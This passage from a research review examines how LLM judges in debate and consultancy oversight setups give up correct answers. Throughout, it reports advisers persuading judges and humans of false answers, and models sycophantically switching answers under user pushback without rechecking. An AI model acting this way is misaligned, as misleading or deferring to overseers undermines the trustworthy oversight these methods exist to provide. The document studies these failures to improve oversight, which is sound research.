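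The controls also show that not just any text next to an answer makes judges more likely to accept it. Empty explanations made judges slightly more sceptical. Mismatched ones made all 14 judges much more sceptical, and on average the judges rejected more than half of the right answers. This is also an error, because an irrelevant explanation does not make a right answer wrong. In both cases the judges seem to have used the answer's fit with its explanation as a substitute for its fit with the image. They still relied on the image to some extent, because when Cai and colleagues replaced the images with blanks for 11 of the judges, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

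The size of the effect varied greatly between judges. The open-weight models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they read plausible explanations. Four of the six proprietary models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded little to any kind of text. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also did so with empty explanations, and plausible explanations did mislead it on a second set of images. The proprietary models ran at their lowest level of reasoning, which may have made them easier to mislead than in ordinary use. However, explanations still raised the ratings of wrong answers in a separate test where judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

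JUPE resembles consultancy more than debate, since no one argues against the proposed answer. It may understate the effect of explanations in both procedures, because its judges saw the answer and the explanation separately, whereas advisers mix them in a single speech. When Cai and colleagues merged the two into one response, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the usual format.

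### When the judge could have answered alone

Many of the main questions were too hard for the judges, which answered only 52% of them correctly on average. If a judge accepts a wrong answer to one of these hard questions, that shows it was easy to mislead, but not that an argument outweighed something it knew. Cai and colleagues therefore built a second set of 70 easy questions, each answered correctly by all, or all but one, of the screening models. GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to these questions, with supporting reasoning, and then reworked the reasoning using the same 41 techniques.

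The 14 judges answered 93% of the easy questions correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of wrong answers shown without an explanation and about 77% of those shown with a persuasive one. The rejection rate fell for 11 of the 14 judges. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had answered every question correctly, but its rejection rate fell by about 6 percentage points when it read the explanations. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 98.5% correctly, and its rate fell by about 7 points.

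So arguments can persuade judges to accept wrong answers even when they know the right ones, but this happens much less often on easy questions than on hard ones. On the easy questions, the net loss is about one correct rejection in thirteen. This set has no plain, empty or mismatched explanations, so we can't tell from it whether ordinary justifications would have done the same damage. The judges also made errors without reading any argument. GPT-5.4 mini could answer nearly all the questions, yet it accepted about 20% of the wrong answers when they came with no explanation. Evidently, the model did not always compare the answer it could produce with the one it was judging.

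If a judge never recalls its own answer, it starts reading less certain than its knowledge would justify, and a weak argument is enough to persuade it. Telling the judge to determine its own answer before checking the proposed one should therefore help. On the main questions, this instruction raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% compared with explanations alone, averaged over 10 judges. Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised it by 25%, although the effects varied by model and one judge became slightly worse.

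### From a stated answer to a specific reason

JUPE compares explanations with no explanation, but an adviser's speech can persuade in several ways at once. Hao and colleagues added these one at a time. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, told it that its previous answer had been the correct option, and showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. In the first condition, the peer only gave the answer, and in the second it also asserted that the answer was correct. The third added generic text that looked like reasoning, calling the option reasonable and consistent with the question without discussing the subject. In the fourth, the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument about the question itself.

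One of these specific arguments concerns GARCH, a statistical model of how the volatility of financial returns changes. Like the argument about sunlight, it starts from a true statement, that the standard version of the model captures how volatile periods cluster. Its conclusion, that the standard version also captures the tendency of bad news to raise volatility more than good news does, is false because that version squares each shock and so loses the difference between gains and losses.

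The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer in 500 trials per condition.

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when the peer gave a specific argument for it. Compared with generic text, a specific argument raised adoption by 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, 25 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18 for Qwen3-Plus. Compared with a bare assertion, generic text raised adoption by 13 points for GPT-4o, lowered it by 12 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and made little difference for Qwen3-Plus.

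Length complicates the comparison, because the generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific argument was about 100 tokens longer again. (A token is a short word or part of one.) Length is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, since the first 130 extra tokens did not make either model more likely to adopt the answer. It is harder to rule out for GPT-4o. If 130 tokens of empty prose added 13 points, another 100 might have added the remaining 9 whatever they contained. Two further runs with different materials make this less likely. In one, generic text added only 2 points over the bare answer, and the specific argument added a further 12. In the other, on 145 selected cases, generic text added 2 points over the assertion and the specific argument 22. A version with all texts cut to the same length would settle whether length explains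 the difference.

The absolute rates are weak evidence about questions that a model can answer correctly alone. Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had appeared to abandon a right answer after reading other models' reasoning, so its rates were bound to be high. The "previous answer" in the prompt matched GPT-4o's actual answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally chosen the answer that the peer defended, so some of the apparent persuasion was GPT-4o returning to its own mistake. The other two models received the same prompts, with previous answers that they had never given. The differences between conditions are more informative than the rates, because every condition shared these flaws.

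In the researchers' main experiment, models wrote arguments without instructions to mislead. GPT-4o kept 487 of its answers to the disputed questions when asked to reconsider and when shown the other copies' answers, but changed them once it also read the copies' reasoning. The reasoning corrected no more of these answers than it spoiled, since 166 went from right to wrong, 146 from wrong to right, and the rest from one wrong answer to another.

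### Selecting advisers for persuasiveness

If specific arguments mislead judges, advisers that argue better could mislead them more. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested this in 2024 and found that the result depends on whether anyone argues back. Judges answered questions about stories they could not read, with the help of arguments and quotations. The researchers made the advisers more persuasive mainly by having one model write up to 32 versions of each argument and a second model choose the one most likely to persuade a judge.

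As consultants became more persuasive, the judge's accuracy fell. Selection improved their arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, so their arguments for incorrect answers had more room to improve. In debate, by contrast, judges were more accurate when two strong debaters met than when two weak ones did, and the stronger a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it defended the true answer.

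The odds model accounts for both results. Selecting the best draft makes a convincing case for a false answer more common, so a lone argument becomes weaker evidence while looking stronger. In debate both sides select their drafts, and the judge can compare the best case for each answer. This works only if the true answer is easier to support. In these experiments it was, partly because a tool marked quotations that matched the story word for word, which meant that an adviser defending a false answer could invent reasoning but not a verified quotation. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when the advisers could use only quotations, less accurate when they could add their own arguments, and least accurate when they could use only arguments.

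With the most persuasive advisers, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the options scored 60%, and a model judge given the same information scored 48%, which is close to chance. These judges therefore knew little that an argument could outweigh. When a judge starts near even odds, any argument with a likelihood ratio above 1 decides the answer. The study shows how persuasiveness changes the value of arguments as evidence, but it does not show whether a strong debate would lead a well-informed judge to abandon right answers. Even in debate, the most common cause of human error was a weak case for the true answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

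### People who were sure and right

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then had them discuss some of the questions with an adviser. In one experiment with 420 students, the last discussion was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in that answer averaged 95 out of 100. An AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of the students who talked to it adopted that answer. Other students saw only a message stating that the wrong answer was correct, and 17% of them adopted it.

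People were easier to persuade when they were less sure of their beliefs. In an earlier experiment, the last discussion was about a question on which students had little confidence, averaging 21 out of 100. When the adviser argued for a false answer to that question, it succeeded 82% of the time. The experiments differed in other ways, but in each of them people with more initial confidence were less likely to be persuaded.

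The 42% figure is remarkable if confidence scores are taken literally, but high confidence is weak evidence of knowledge here because Jones and colleagues chose questions that tend to fool people. They treat a confidence of 0 as a pure guess and 100 as certainty, so a score of 95 corresponds to odds of about 39 to 1, and only an extraordinary argument should overturn a belief held at those odds. In the first two experiments, however, students averaged 64 on this scale and answered 49% of the questions correctly, no better than chance. They were also very sure of some of their wrong answers. Someone who realised this would be right to give way to a fairly modest argument.

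A comparison of true and false advice shows that confidence did go with some real knowledge. When students in the 420-person experiment received no feedback on their accuracy, advisers that disagreed with them during the earlier discussions persuaded them of true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. For bare messages, the rates were 25% and 32%. Hearing the reasons made students better at telling good advice from bad (the signal detection measure *d*′ was about 0.9 for conversations and slightly below zero for messages) and much readier to accept either (*c* was −0.4 for conversations and +0.6 for messages). This comparison is exploratory, and each adviser was either right or wrong throughout these earlier discussions, so a student's growing trust or suspicion may have contributed. On questions where students had little confidence, true advice was no more persuasive than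 false advice, perhaps because they knew too little to find the faults in a false argument.

### Model persuaders and human persuaders

Models may be more persuasive than people because they argue more soundly, or because they make any answer sound acceptable. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared human and model persuaders in a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Some quiz takers chatted with a person and others with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to promote the right or the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues similarly compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using questions on which people were confident. In the final discussion, the adviser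 always disagreed with the person they were advising.

| Study and persuader | True advice accepted | False advice accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| Jones and colleagues, people | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | +0.03 |
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |

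The two rightmost columns are calculated from the published percentages. The studies are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues count every final answer that matched the persuader's, including those the quiz taker would have given anyway. Within each study, however, people agreed with the model more often than with human persuaders, and the difference was larger for false answers than for true ones. They were no better at judging whether the model's answers were right than whether the human persuaders' were. In the quiz, Claude's false advice lowered accuracy and its true advice raised it.

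Liu and colleagues analysed the messages and suggest that Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders because it expressed more conviction. Results from Jones and colleagues fit this explanation. Human advisers arguing for a false answer succeeded 26% of the time if they had earlier rejected that answer themselves, compared with 43% if they had chosen it. People's doubt apparently showed in what they wrote, and models may reveal less of it. But GPT-5's typical message was also about four times as long as a person's (237 characters against 56). Conviction, length and the content of the arguments all differed, so we cannot tell from these comparisons which of them made the models more persuasive.

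### Whether quality is the right word

Cai and colleagues found that plain justifications lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points and deliberately persuasive ones lowered it by 12.5. These results do not support the view that judges lose right answers because the opposing arguments are skillfully persuasive. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the texts contained, on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain explanations scored about 1.5, and averages for the 41 persuasive techniques ranged from about 1.8 to 3. Across those techniques, the correlation between the amount of rhetoric and the fall in rejection was zero. Threats had the highest rating and lowered rejection by 15.2 points, while a style that packs in information had the lowest rating and lowered it by 14.4.

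Logical support does not predict the effect well either. Another model estimated how strongly each kind of explanation implied its answer. Plain explanations scored highest at 0.70 and reasoning traces scored lowest of the plausible kinds at 0.49, yet reasoning traces misled the judges slightly more. A mark on the picture could also add to an explanation's effect. On a set of questions about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the rate fell to 50.3%. The judges seem to have taken the box, which showed where the object was, as evidence that the object was the right answer.

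These findings suggest a threshold. An explanation has to address the question and lead to the proposed answer, which the empty and mismatched controls did not do. Once it does, extra polish adds little when no one is arguing for another answer. "Plausible, question-specific support" is a more accurate name for the cause than "argument quality", and Cai and colleagues call the result "plausibility capture". However, the threshold may partly reflect the narrow range of texts, and a wider range might have revealed differences. One model wrote nearly all the explanations, to nearly the same length, and human raters found the reasoning traces and persuasive versions about equally coherent.

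When a judge has two arguments to compare, their relative quality clearly matters. In the 2024 debates about stories, better debaters beat worse ones, and judges often went wrong because the case for the true answer was weak. A consultant defending Mercury needs only a plausible paragraph about sunlight. In a debate, the same paragraph succeeds if the adviser defending Venus fails to explain why sunlight does not settle the question.

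A filter that removed flattery, threats and emotional appeals would not protect a judge from the plain justifications, which did as much damage. Checking whether an argument is coherent would not help either, since the misleading ones were coherent. The judge has to test the specific claim the argument depends on, such as the position of a line on a chart or the inference from sunlight to temperature, or hear from an adviser that has tested it.

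## Deferring to a stated answer without checking it

A judge can also give up a right answer without weighing any argument for the wrong one. In the invented debate about the hottest planet, a judge who defers would answer "Mercury" without checking whether the argument about sunlight is sound.

A judge may copy an answer without checking it because the transcript contains it, perhaps many times. It may defer to a speaker who sounds like an expert or has usually been right. Or it may summarise who said what instead of solving the problem itself.

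None of these routes depends on the adviser's reasons, so flips caused by deference should still occur when the judge sees only the stated answer. Let *r* be the re-asking rate, *s* the rate of harmful flips when the judge sees only the stated answer, and *f* the rate when it sees the full speech. Then *s* − *r* estimates deference to the bare answer, and *f* − *s* estimates what the reasons add. Both estimates can be misleading. A judge that reads only "Mercury" may think of the argument about sunlight by itself, in which case *s* − *r* counts persuasion as deference. Reasons can also make an adviser look competent, which encourages deference, although Cai and colleagues' empty explanations did not make judges more accepting.

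### The same challenge without its reasons

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, removed the reasons supporting a challenge in stages. Eight models reasoned through multiple-choice questions from five tests. When two models disagreed, the researchers used one model's answer to challenge the other. Exactly one of the two answers was correct. The table shows how often models adopted the challenger's answer, averaged over the eight models. The last row, in which a model compared both answers in a single prompt, is calculated from the results for individual models.

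| Form of the challenge | Wrong challenge accepted | Right challenge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Answer only, with a request to assess it | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |

Flips from right to wrong fell from 45% to 16% when the challenge gave only an answer instead of full reasoning. By this comparison, the reasoning accounts for most of the flips. Some of the remaining 16% may be ordinary instability, because Kim and Khashabi did not test simply asking the question again, and right answers to questions on which models disagree tend to be partly luck.

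But "The answer should be C" gives no reasons either, and it overturned 76% of right answers, far more than a full argument did. The wording probably explains much of the gap. The answer-only challenge included an instruction for the model to consider its own earlier analysis, whereas the flat statement reads like a correction from someone who has the answer key. An experiment that removes the reasons must therefore keep the rest of the request the same, or it may measure the effect of the wording instead.

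The quality of the reasons also mattered. Another model scored the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, a full rebuttal's reasoning scored 0.9 points higher than the original answer's when the rebuttal succeeded and 2.6 points lower when it failed.

People also defer to answers stated without an argument, though less often. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, some of the confident students accepted the wrong answer when a message merely asserted it.

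### An answer that nobody gives

Models can defer to a stated answer even when it is attributed to no one. Hu and Qu asked six open-weight models questions from seven datasets, then asked again after inserting six identical, unattributed lines reading "The answer is X", where X was the wrong option that the model had rated most likely. The models changed 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked them to double-check.

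The models abandoned some right answers even when the inserted text did not state a wrong one. Six neutral lines, such as a reminder to review the question carefully, led them to abandon 19.7% of right answers, and six lines stating the right answer led them to abandon 25.7%. Compared with these two conditions, stating a wrong answer raised the rate by roughly 41 to 47 percentage points.

The effect did not depend on exact wording, since six paraphrases of the statement overturned 65.9% of right answers. It also persisted when two of the models had to write an answer without seeing the options. There, the statement overturned 75.4% of right answers. That was only 26.5 points more than asking again, which must therefore have overturned nearly half of them.

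High initial confidence did little to protect models. When a model had given its right answer a probability above 99%, the unattributed lines still changed its answer between 52% and 70% of the time. After switching from a right answer to a wrong one, models gave the wrong answer an average probability of 92%. A judge's confidence after reading a transcript is therefore a poor sign of whether it has checked the stated answer.

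In a smaller experiment with two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and Qu varied the number of lines and speakers.

| Source of the lines | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same line, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Different named speakers | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

One unattributed line overturned 91.6% of right answers, and repeating it made it less effective. Hu and Qu suggest that one line looks like a concise cue, whereas six identical lines look like tampering. A line from one named speaker overturned only 51.3%. The name may have marked the statement as someone's opinion, which a model can discount, while an unattributed line may look like part of the question. Debate transcripts name their speakers, so the figures for named speakers are the better guide to what a judge would do.

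Hu and Qu think the models treat the stated answer as evidence. In another test, the same two models gave it less weight when the prompt described it as an unrelated random string, and flips fell from 97% to 52%. But a random string is not evidence, and it still overturned about half of the right answers, which looks more like copying. When the lines in a control named an option that did not exist, only 15.2% of right answers were overturned. Answer-like text alone therefore does little damage, but the control can't show whether the models would have copied the invalid option, because Hu and Qu counted only the probabilities of valid ones.

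All six models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and in the main tests they had to choose an option without writing any reasoning. The results show how strongly a stated answer influences a model that answers immediately. A larger judge that reasons first may resist that influence better.

### Repeated arguments and the illusory truth effect

An adviser in a debate may make the same point in several ways. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) compared this kind of repetition with independent evidence. Four models answered contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and then read up to ten documents that opposed their answers. The documents either came from different web pages or were paraphrases of a single document.

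| Model | Changed its answer after distinct documents | Changed its answer after paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than distinct documents did in every model, although for Llama-3.1-70B distinct documents changed more when there were only one or two, and paraphrases changed more as the number grew. Paraphrases should change fewer answers, because they add no new evidence. Suppose a judge is 95% sure of an answer, with odds of 19 to 1, and reads a document whose evidence against that answer has a likelihood ratio of 2. Its odds should fall to 9.5 to 1, and reading four paraphrases of the document should not lower them further. If the judge treats all five texts as independent, it divides its odds by 2⁵ = 32 and ends up only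 37% sure.

Double counting may not explain the whole difference. An OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than passages copied from web pages. The models that labelled the original passages rated about three quarters of them as weak evidence. The questions were also controversial, so a changed answer was not necessarily wrong. When Llama-3.1-70B began with one document on each side, repetition had less effect and distinct documents kept more of their effect. Paraphrases still had the larger effect in some tests of the smaller models. A debate always supplies an opposing text, which may protect stronger judges more than weaker ones.

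Naphade compares the result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported the effect in 1977. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who showed in a separate test that they knew the correct fact. Fazio and colleagues called this knowledge neglect. A familiar statement is easy to process, and people sometimes rely on that ease instead of consulting what they know.

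This would mean that a judge that answers "Venus" ten times out of ten may not use that knowledge when a transcript keeps mentioning Mercury. The human and model effects may still have different causes, because ease of processing is an explanation of human judgments and Naphade measured only the models' answers. Also, in Hu and Qu's experiment, repeating the same line weakened its effect.

### Who seems to be speaking

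A judge may also adopt an answer because of its source. In Hu and Qu's main experiment, the rate of harmful flips was 66.5% when the six lines were unattributed, 79.4% when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors, and 57.4% when they were attributed to numbered people. Most of the increase with experts came from the sentence introducing the panel, and the word "Expert" before each line added little. When the options were hidden, the panel's advantage over unattributed lines shrank to 2 percentage points.

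How a challenge is presented also affects how readily a model yields. In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side condition, each model saw the question, its own original answer and the challenger's reasoning together, and had to choose the more accurate answer. Seven of the eight models abandoned fewer right answers this way than when a user presented the same reasoning as a rebuttal in conversation. GPT-4.1 abandoned 13% instead of 24%, and Llama-3.3-70B abandoned 43% instead of 80%. The exception, GPT-4o mini, abandoned 36% instead of 27%.

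Models also accepted more correct challenges in conversation. The averages in the table give similar discriminability in the two settings (*d*′ = 0.54 in conversation and 0.64 side by side), but the criterion moved from slightly sceptical side by side (*c* = +0.18) to slightly accepting in conversation (*c* = −0.15). In conversation, the models were therefore more willing to agree with a user but only slightly worse at telling good challenges from bad ones. A debate is closer to the side-by-side setting because the judge has two answers to compare. A consultancy in which the judge exchanges messages with one adviser is closer to a conversation, so deference should be a greater danger there.

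Kenton and colleagues found a sign of deference in open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. Judges were about as likely to side with the consultant when its answer was wrong as when it was right. They were much better at rejecting a wrong choice in open debate, where an opponent disputed it. Deference would produce this pattern, but so would equally convincing arguments for right and wrong answers, and the experiment did not test judges who saw the consultant's answer without its arguments.

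Human judges respond to what they believe about an adviser's record. In the first of two studies, Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a chatbot was correct most of the time, but not always. Each person answered four difficult two-option questions on medicine, law or the constructed language Lojban, and then discussed them with the chatbot, which gave the right answer to three. On average, people's estimated probability that the chatbot's answer was correct rose from 53% to 81%. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right (0.80 against 1.51 in log-odds).

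That much trust was nearly justified. If an adviser is right three times out of four on two-option questions, and is at least as reliable on this one, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. A person who starts out 53% sure of that answer should then be about 77% sure. But someone who is 95% sure of the other answer should keep it, and still be 86% sure, after the same adviser disagrees. Recchia and colleagues' participants started with only 55% of their answers right, so the study shows how people defer when they know little. It didn't test whether they would abandon an answer they knew.

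Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the answer it preferred than the other half did (1.07 against 1.60 in log-odds) and were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. As with the sceptical judges described earlier, people who put less trust in an adviser that is usually right also reject more of its correct answers.

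In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and then researched each one online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even in a group that could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Participants may have taken support for any one of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion. So a judge can spend a long time checking an answer and still be misled if that answer determines what the judge looks for.

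### Summaries in place of solutions

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues examined whether judges still work through a problem themselves once a critic has given an opinion. The critic was a copy of the model that proposed the solution, and the judge was a weaker model. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic. Neither condition forced a model to argue for an answer it thought was wrong.

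The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision *P* (the share of a judge's "correct" labels that are right, for example) and recall *R* (the share of correct solutions that the judge labels "correct"):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Macro-F1 is the average of this score for correct solutions and for incorrect ones, so a judge cannot do well by accepting every solution. The researchers also reviewed the judges' written explanations and recorded how often a judge had worked through the problem for itself. The table gives this verification rate for correct verdicts.

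| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Verified without critic | Verified with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
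| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points, which is probably the safer estimate. In the last two pairings, debate made no significant difference, and the judges checked much less after a critic had spoken. The drop was larger when the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening statement. The verification rate then fell from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B.

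Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at classifying solutions than a judge who sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's opinion as a claim to verify. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges mostly summarised what the critics had said. Because there were only five pairings and both conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

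The judges that stopped checking did not become less accurate on average, because they had exchanged their own assessment for one of about the same quality. Deferring does harm when the critic is wrong and the judge would have been right. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported that judges' recall was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. It fell from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss-20B, from 0.88 to 0.47 for Qwen3.5-35B, and from 0.78 to 0.52 for Qwen3-4B. Problems that fool a critic are likely to be harder for a judge too, which must account for some of the drop.

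The researchers suspect that much of the judges' behaviour is "rubber stamping". The judges did resist some of the critic's errors, though, since a judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of zero whenever the critic was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B's result also casts doubt on the verification rates, because this judge wrote out its own check in 98% of its correct debate verdicts but still did badly when the critic was wrong. A judge can write a derivation to fit the critic's conclusion, just as Recchia and colleagues' participants could do research that led them to the adviser's answer.

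The June work added mathematics problems, bringing the number of comparisons to eight. Debate beat consultancy in five of them, including the one in which gpt-oss-20B judged mathematics. But that judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution, 0.682 when the proposer also defended it and 0.746 in a full debate, so the critic only made up for the harm done by the proposer's extra speeches. The other two judges also lost between 8 and 11 points on mathematics when the proposer defended its solution. Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that this defence made judges agree with wrong solutions. The proposer gave more reasons and also insisted more, so the loss could come from persuasion, deference or both.

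One commenter objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge that accepts and rejects equally often, even if it is guessing. The researchers recalculated the results with Youden's J, which scores any random judge at zero, and debate still helped in the same five comparisons. The commenter also pointed out that a critic who is free to agree is more like another grader than an opponent. A debater assigned to the other side gives the judge no verdict to copy, so judges may defer less in this way in ordinary debate.

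### Recomputing and merely switching

A changed answer does not by itself show whether the judge checked anything. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated replies that recomputed the answer from replies that only switched. They replayed conversations in which a user pushed back on a model's answer, and compared each with the same conversation without the pushback. In one set of tasks, the model had to track two counters through many rounds of arithmetic and decide whether one passed a threshold. They classed a reply as recomputing if it contained at least three intermediate values.

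Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly recomputed its answer when users pushed back. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without pushback, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil forms of pushback. Between 85% and 94% of those replies reached the right answer. When a user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, replies in which the model recomputed accounted for 29.7 percentage points of the increase in changed answers, and the other replies accounted for 2.2. The model abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

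Under the same pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer, and did so in 98% of the replies that showed no work. Those replies accounted for 51.3 points of the increase, compared with 12.3 for replies that recomputed the answer. The model gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A model might check an answer without showing its work, but if this one had, it should not have given up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

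Models also differ in whether they yield more to a stated answer or to expressed doubt. Huang and Zhang tested this on short moral scenarios, with users who either asserted the opposite verdict or questioned the model's verdict without proposing another. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when a fairly confident user stated the opposite, but only 5 points more often when a user expressed mild doubt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the increases were 3 and 15 points. Across ten models, susceptibility to one kind of pushback was almost uncorrelated with susceptibility to the other (average correlation −0.01). A control that only expresses doubt therefore can't replace one that states an answer.

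### Asking the judge to reason

Kenton and colleagues suspect that models have had more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, which would help to explain why judges don't check a stated answer themselves. A model asked a question directly works out the answer, as its training rewarded, but a model given a long exchange to assess may summarise it instead, because that is also a familiar task. Kenton and colleagues proposed training judges on debates to see whether that would help, but did not try it in their 2024 experiments.

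Kenton and colleagues tested an apparently simpler remedy. Their judges answered immediately by default, but in a separate test they reasoned step by step first. This lowered accuracy or made no significant difference, although it should have helped if judges err because they do not think about the question. Kenton and colleagues guessed that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning and disregarded better reasoning from the debaters, which would be the opposite of deference.

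The result does not rule out deference. Judges reasoned only after reading the transcript, and step-by-step reasoning about a transcript can be just a summary of it. Naphade found that asking for reasoning shifted models' answers by less than one percentage point, but the models had already answered when they were asked. Cai and colleagues had some success when they told judges to work out their own answer before checking the proposed one. The judges in the 2024 test were also weak by current standards (the strongest was Gemini Pro 1.5), and a judge that makes mistakes in its own working may do better to trust the debaters.

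Huang and Zhang tested whether a model is more likely to keep an answer under pushback when the conversation already contains its derivation. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier replies to 21 of the arithmetic tasks with prepared texts. Pushback made the model abandon the right answer 4 to 6 percentage points more often than in the control when the text contained a full, correct derivation, and 17 to 32 points more often when it gave only the final value and the verdict. A derivation with one planted error also made the model more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer when a user disputed it. This effect was weaker, since the model still corrected the answer in 57% of replies to one form of dispute and 38% to another. On a new set of problems, the benefit of correct derivations was no longer clear.

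## Long transcripts, irrelevant text and divided attention

A judge could also give up a right answer simply because it handles long transcripts badly. In the invented debate about the hottest planet, the judge could miss the one useful sentence about Venus's atmosphere among the paragraphs about craters and spacecraft.

Irrelevant text in a transcript could harm a judge's accuracy in several ways. Added length may lower accuracy whatever the text contains. Irrelevant material may reduce the influence of relevant material on the answer. A judge with limited attention may miss the one point that settles the question. Any of these can hurt a judge that depends on the transcript, but they can do much less harm to one that already knows the answer.

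### What a judge that knows the answer can lose

Suppose the judge can answer correctly, without the debate, that Venus is hotter. It still has to read the question, recall the relevant fact and turn it into a verdict. Length alone can cause a harmful flip only if the extra text interferes with one of these steps, for example by making recall less reliable at the end of a long prompt.

The judge needs no evidence from the transcript, so irrelevant text can only compete with the judge's own knowledge. Suppose the text halves the logarithm of the judge's odds on the right answer. Odds of 99 to 1 then shrink to about 10 to 1, and a judge that samples its answers according to these odds is wrong 9% of the time instead of 1%. A judge that always gives its most likely answer still answers correctly, because halving the logarithm cannot turn odds in favour of the right answer into odds against it.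 The text changes that judge's answer only if it also pushes the judge towards the wrong one.

Missing a point is harmless by itself. A judge that overlooks the sentence about Venus's atmosphere is no worse off than in direct question answering, where it never saw that sentence. The oversight matters only if the judge also read the argument about sunlight, which the sentence was replying to, and gave it weight. On questions the judge would answer correctly alone, inattention therefore causes errors only when the transcript also contains a wrong argument or states a wrong answer.

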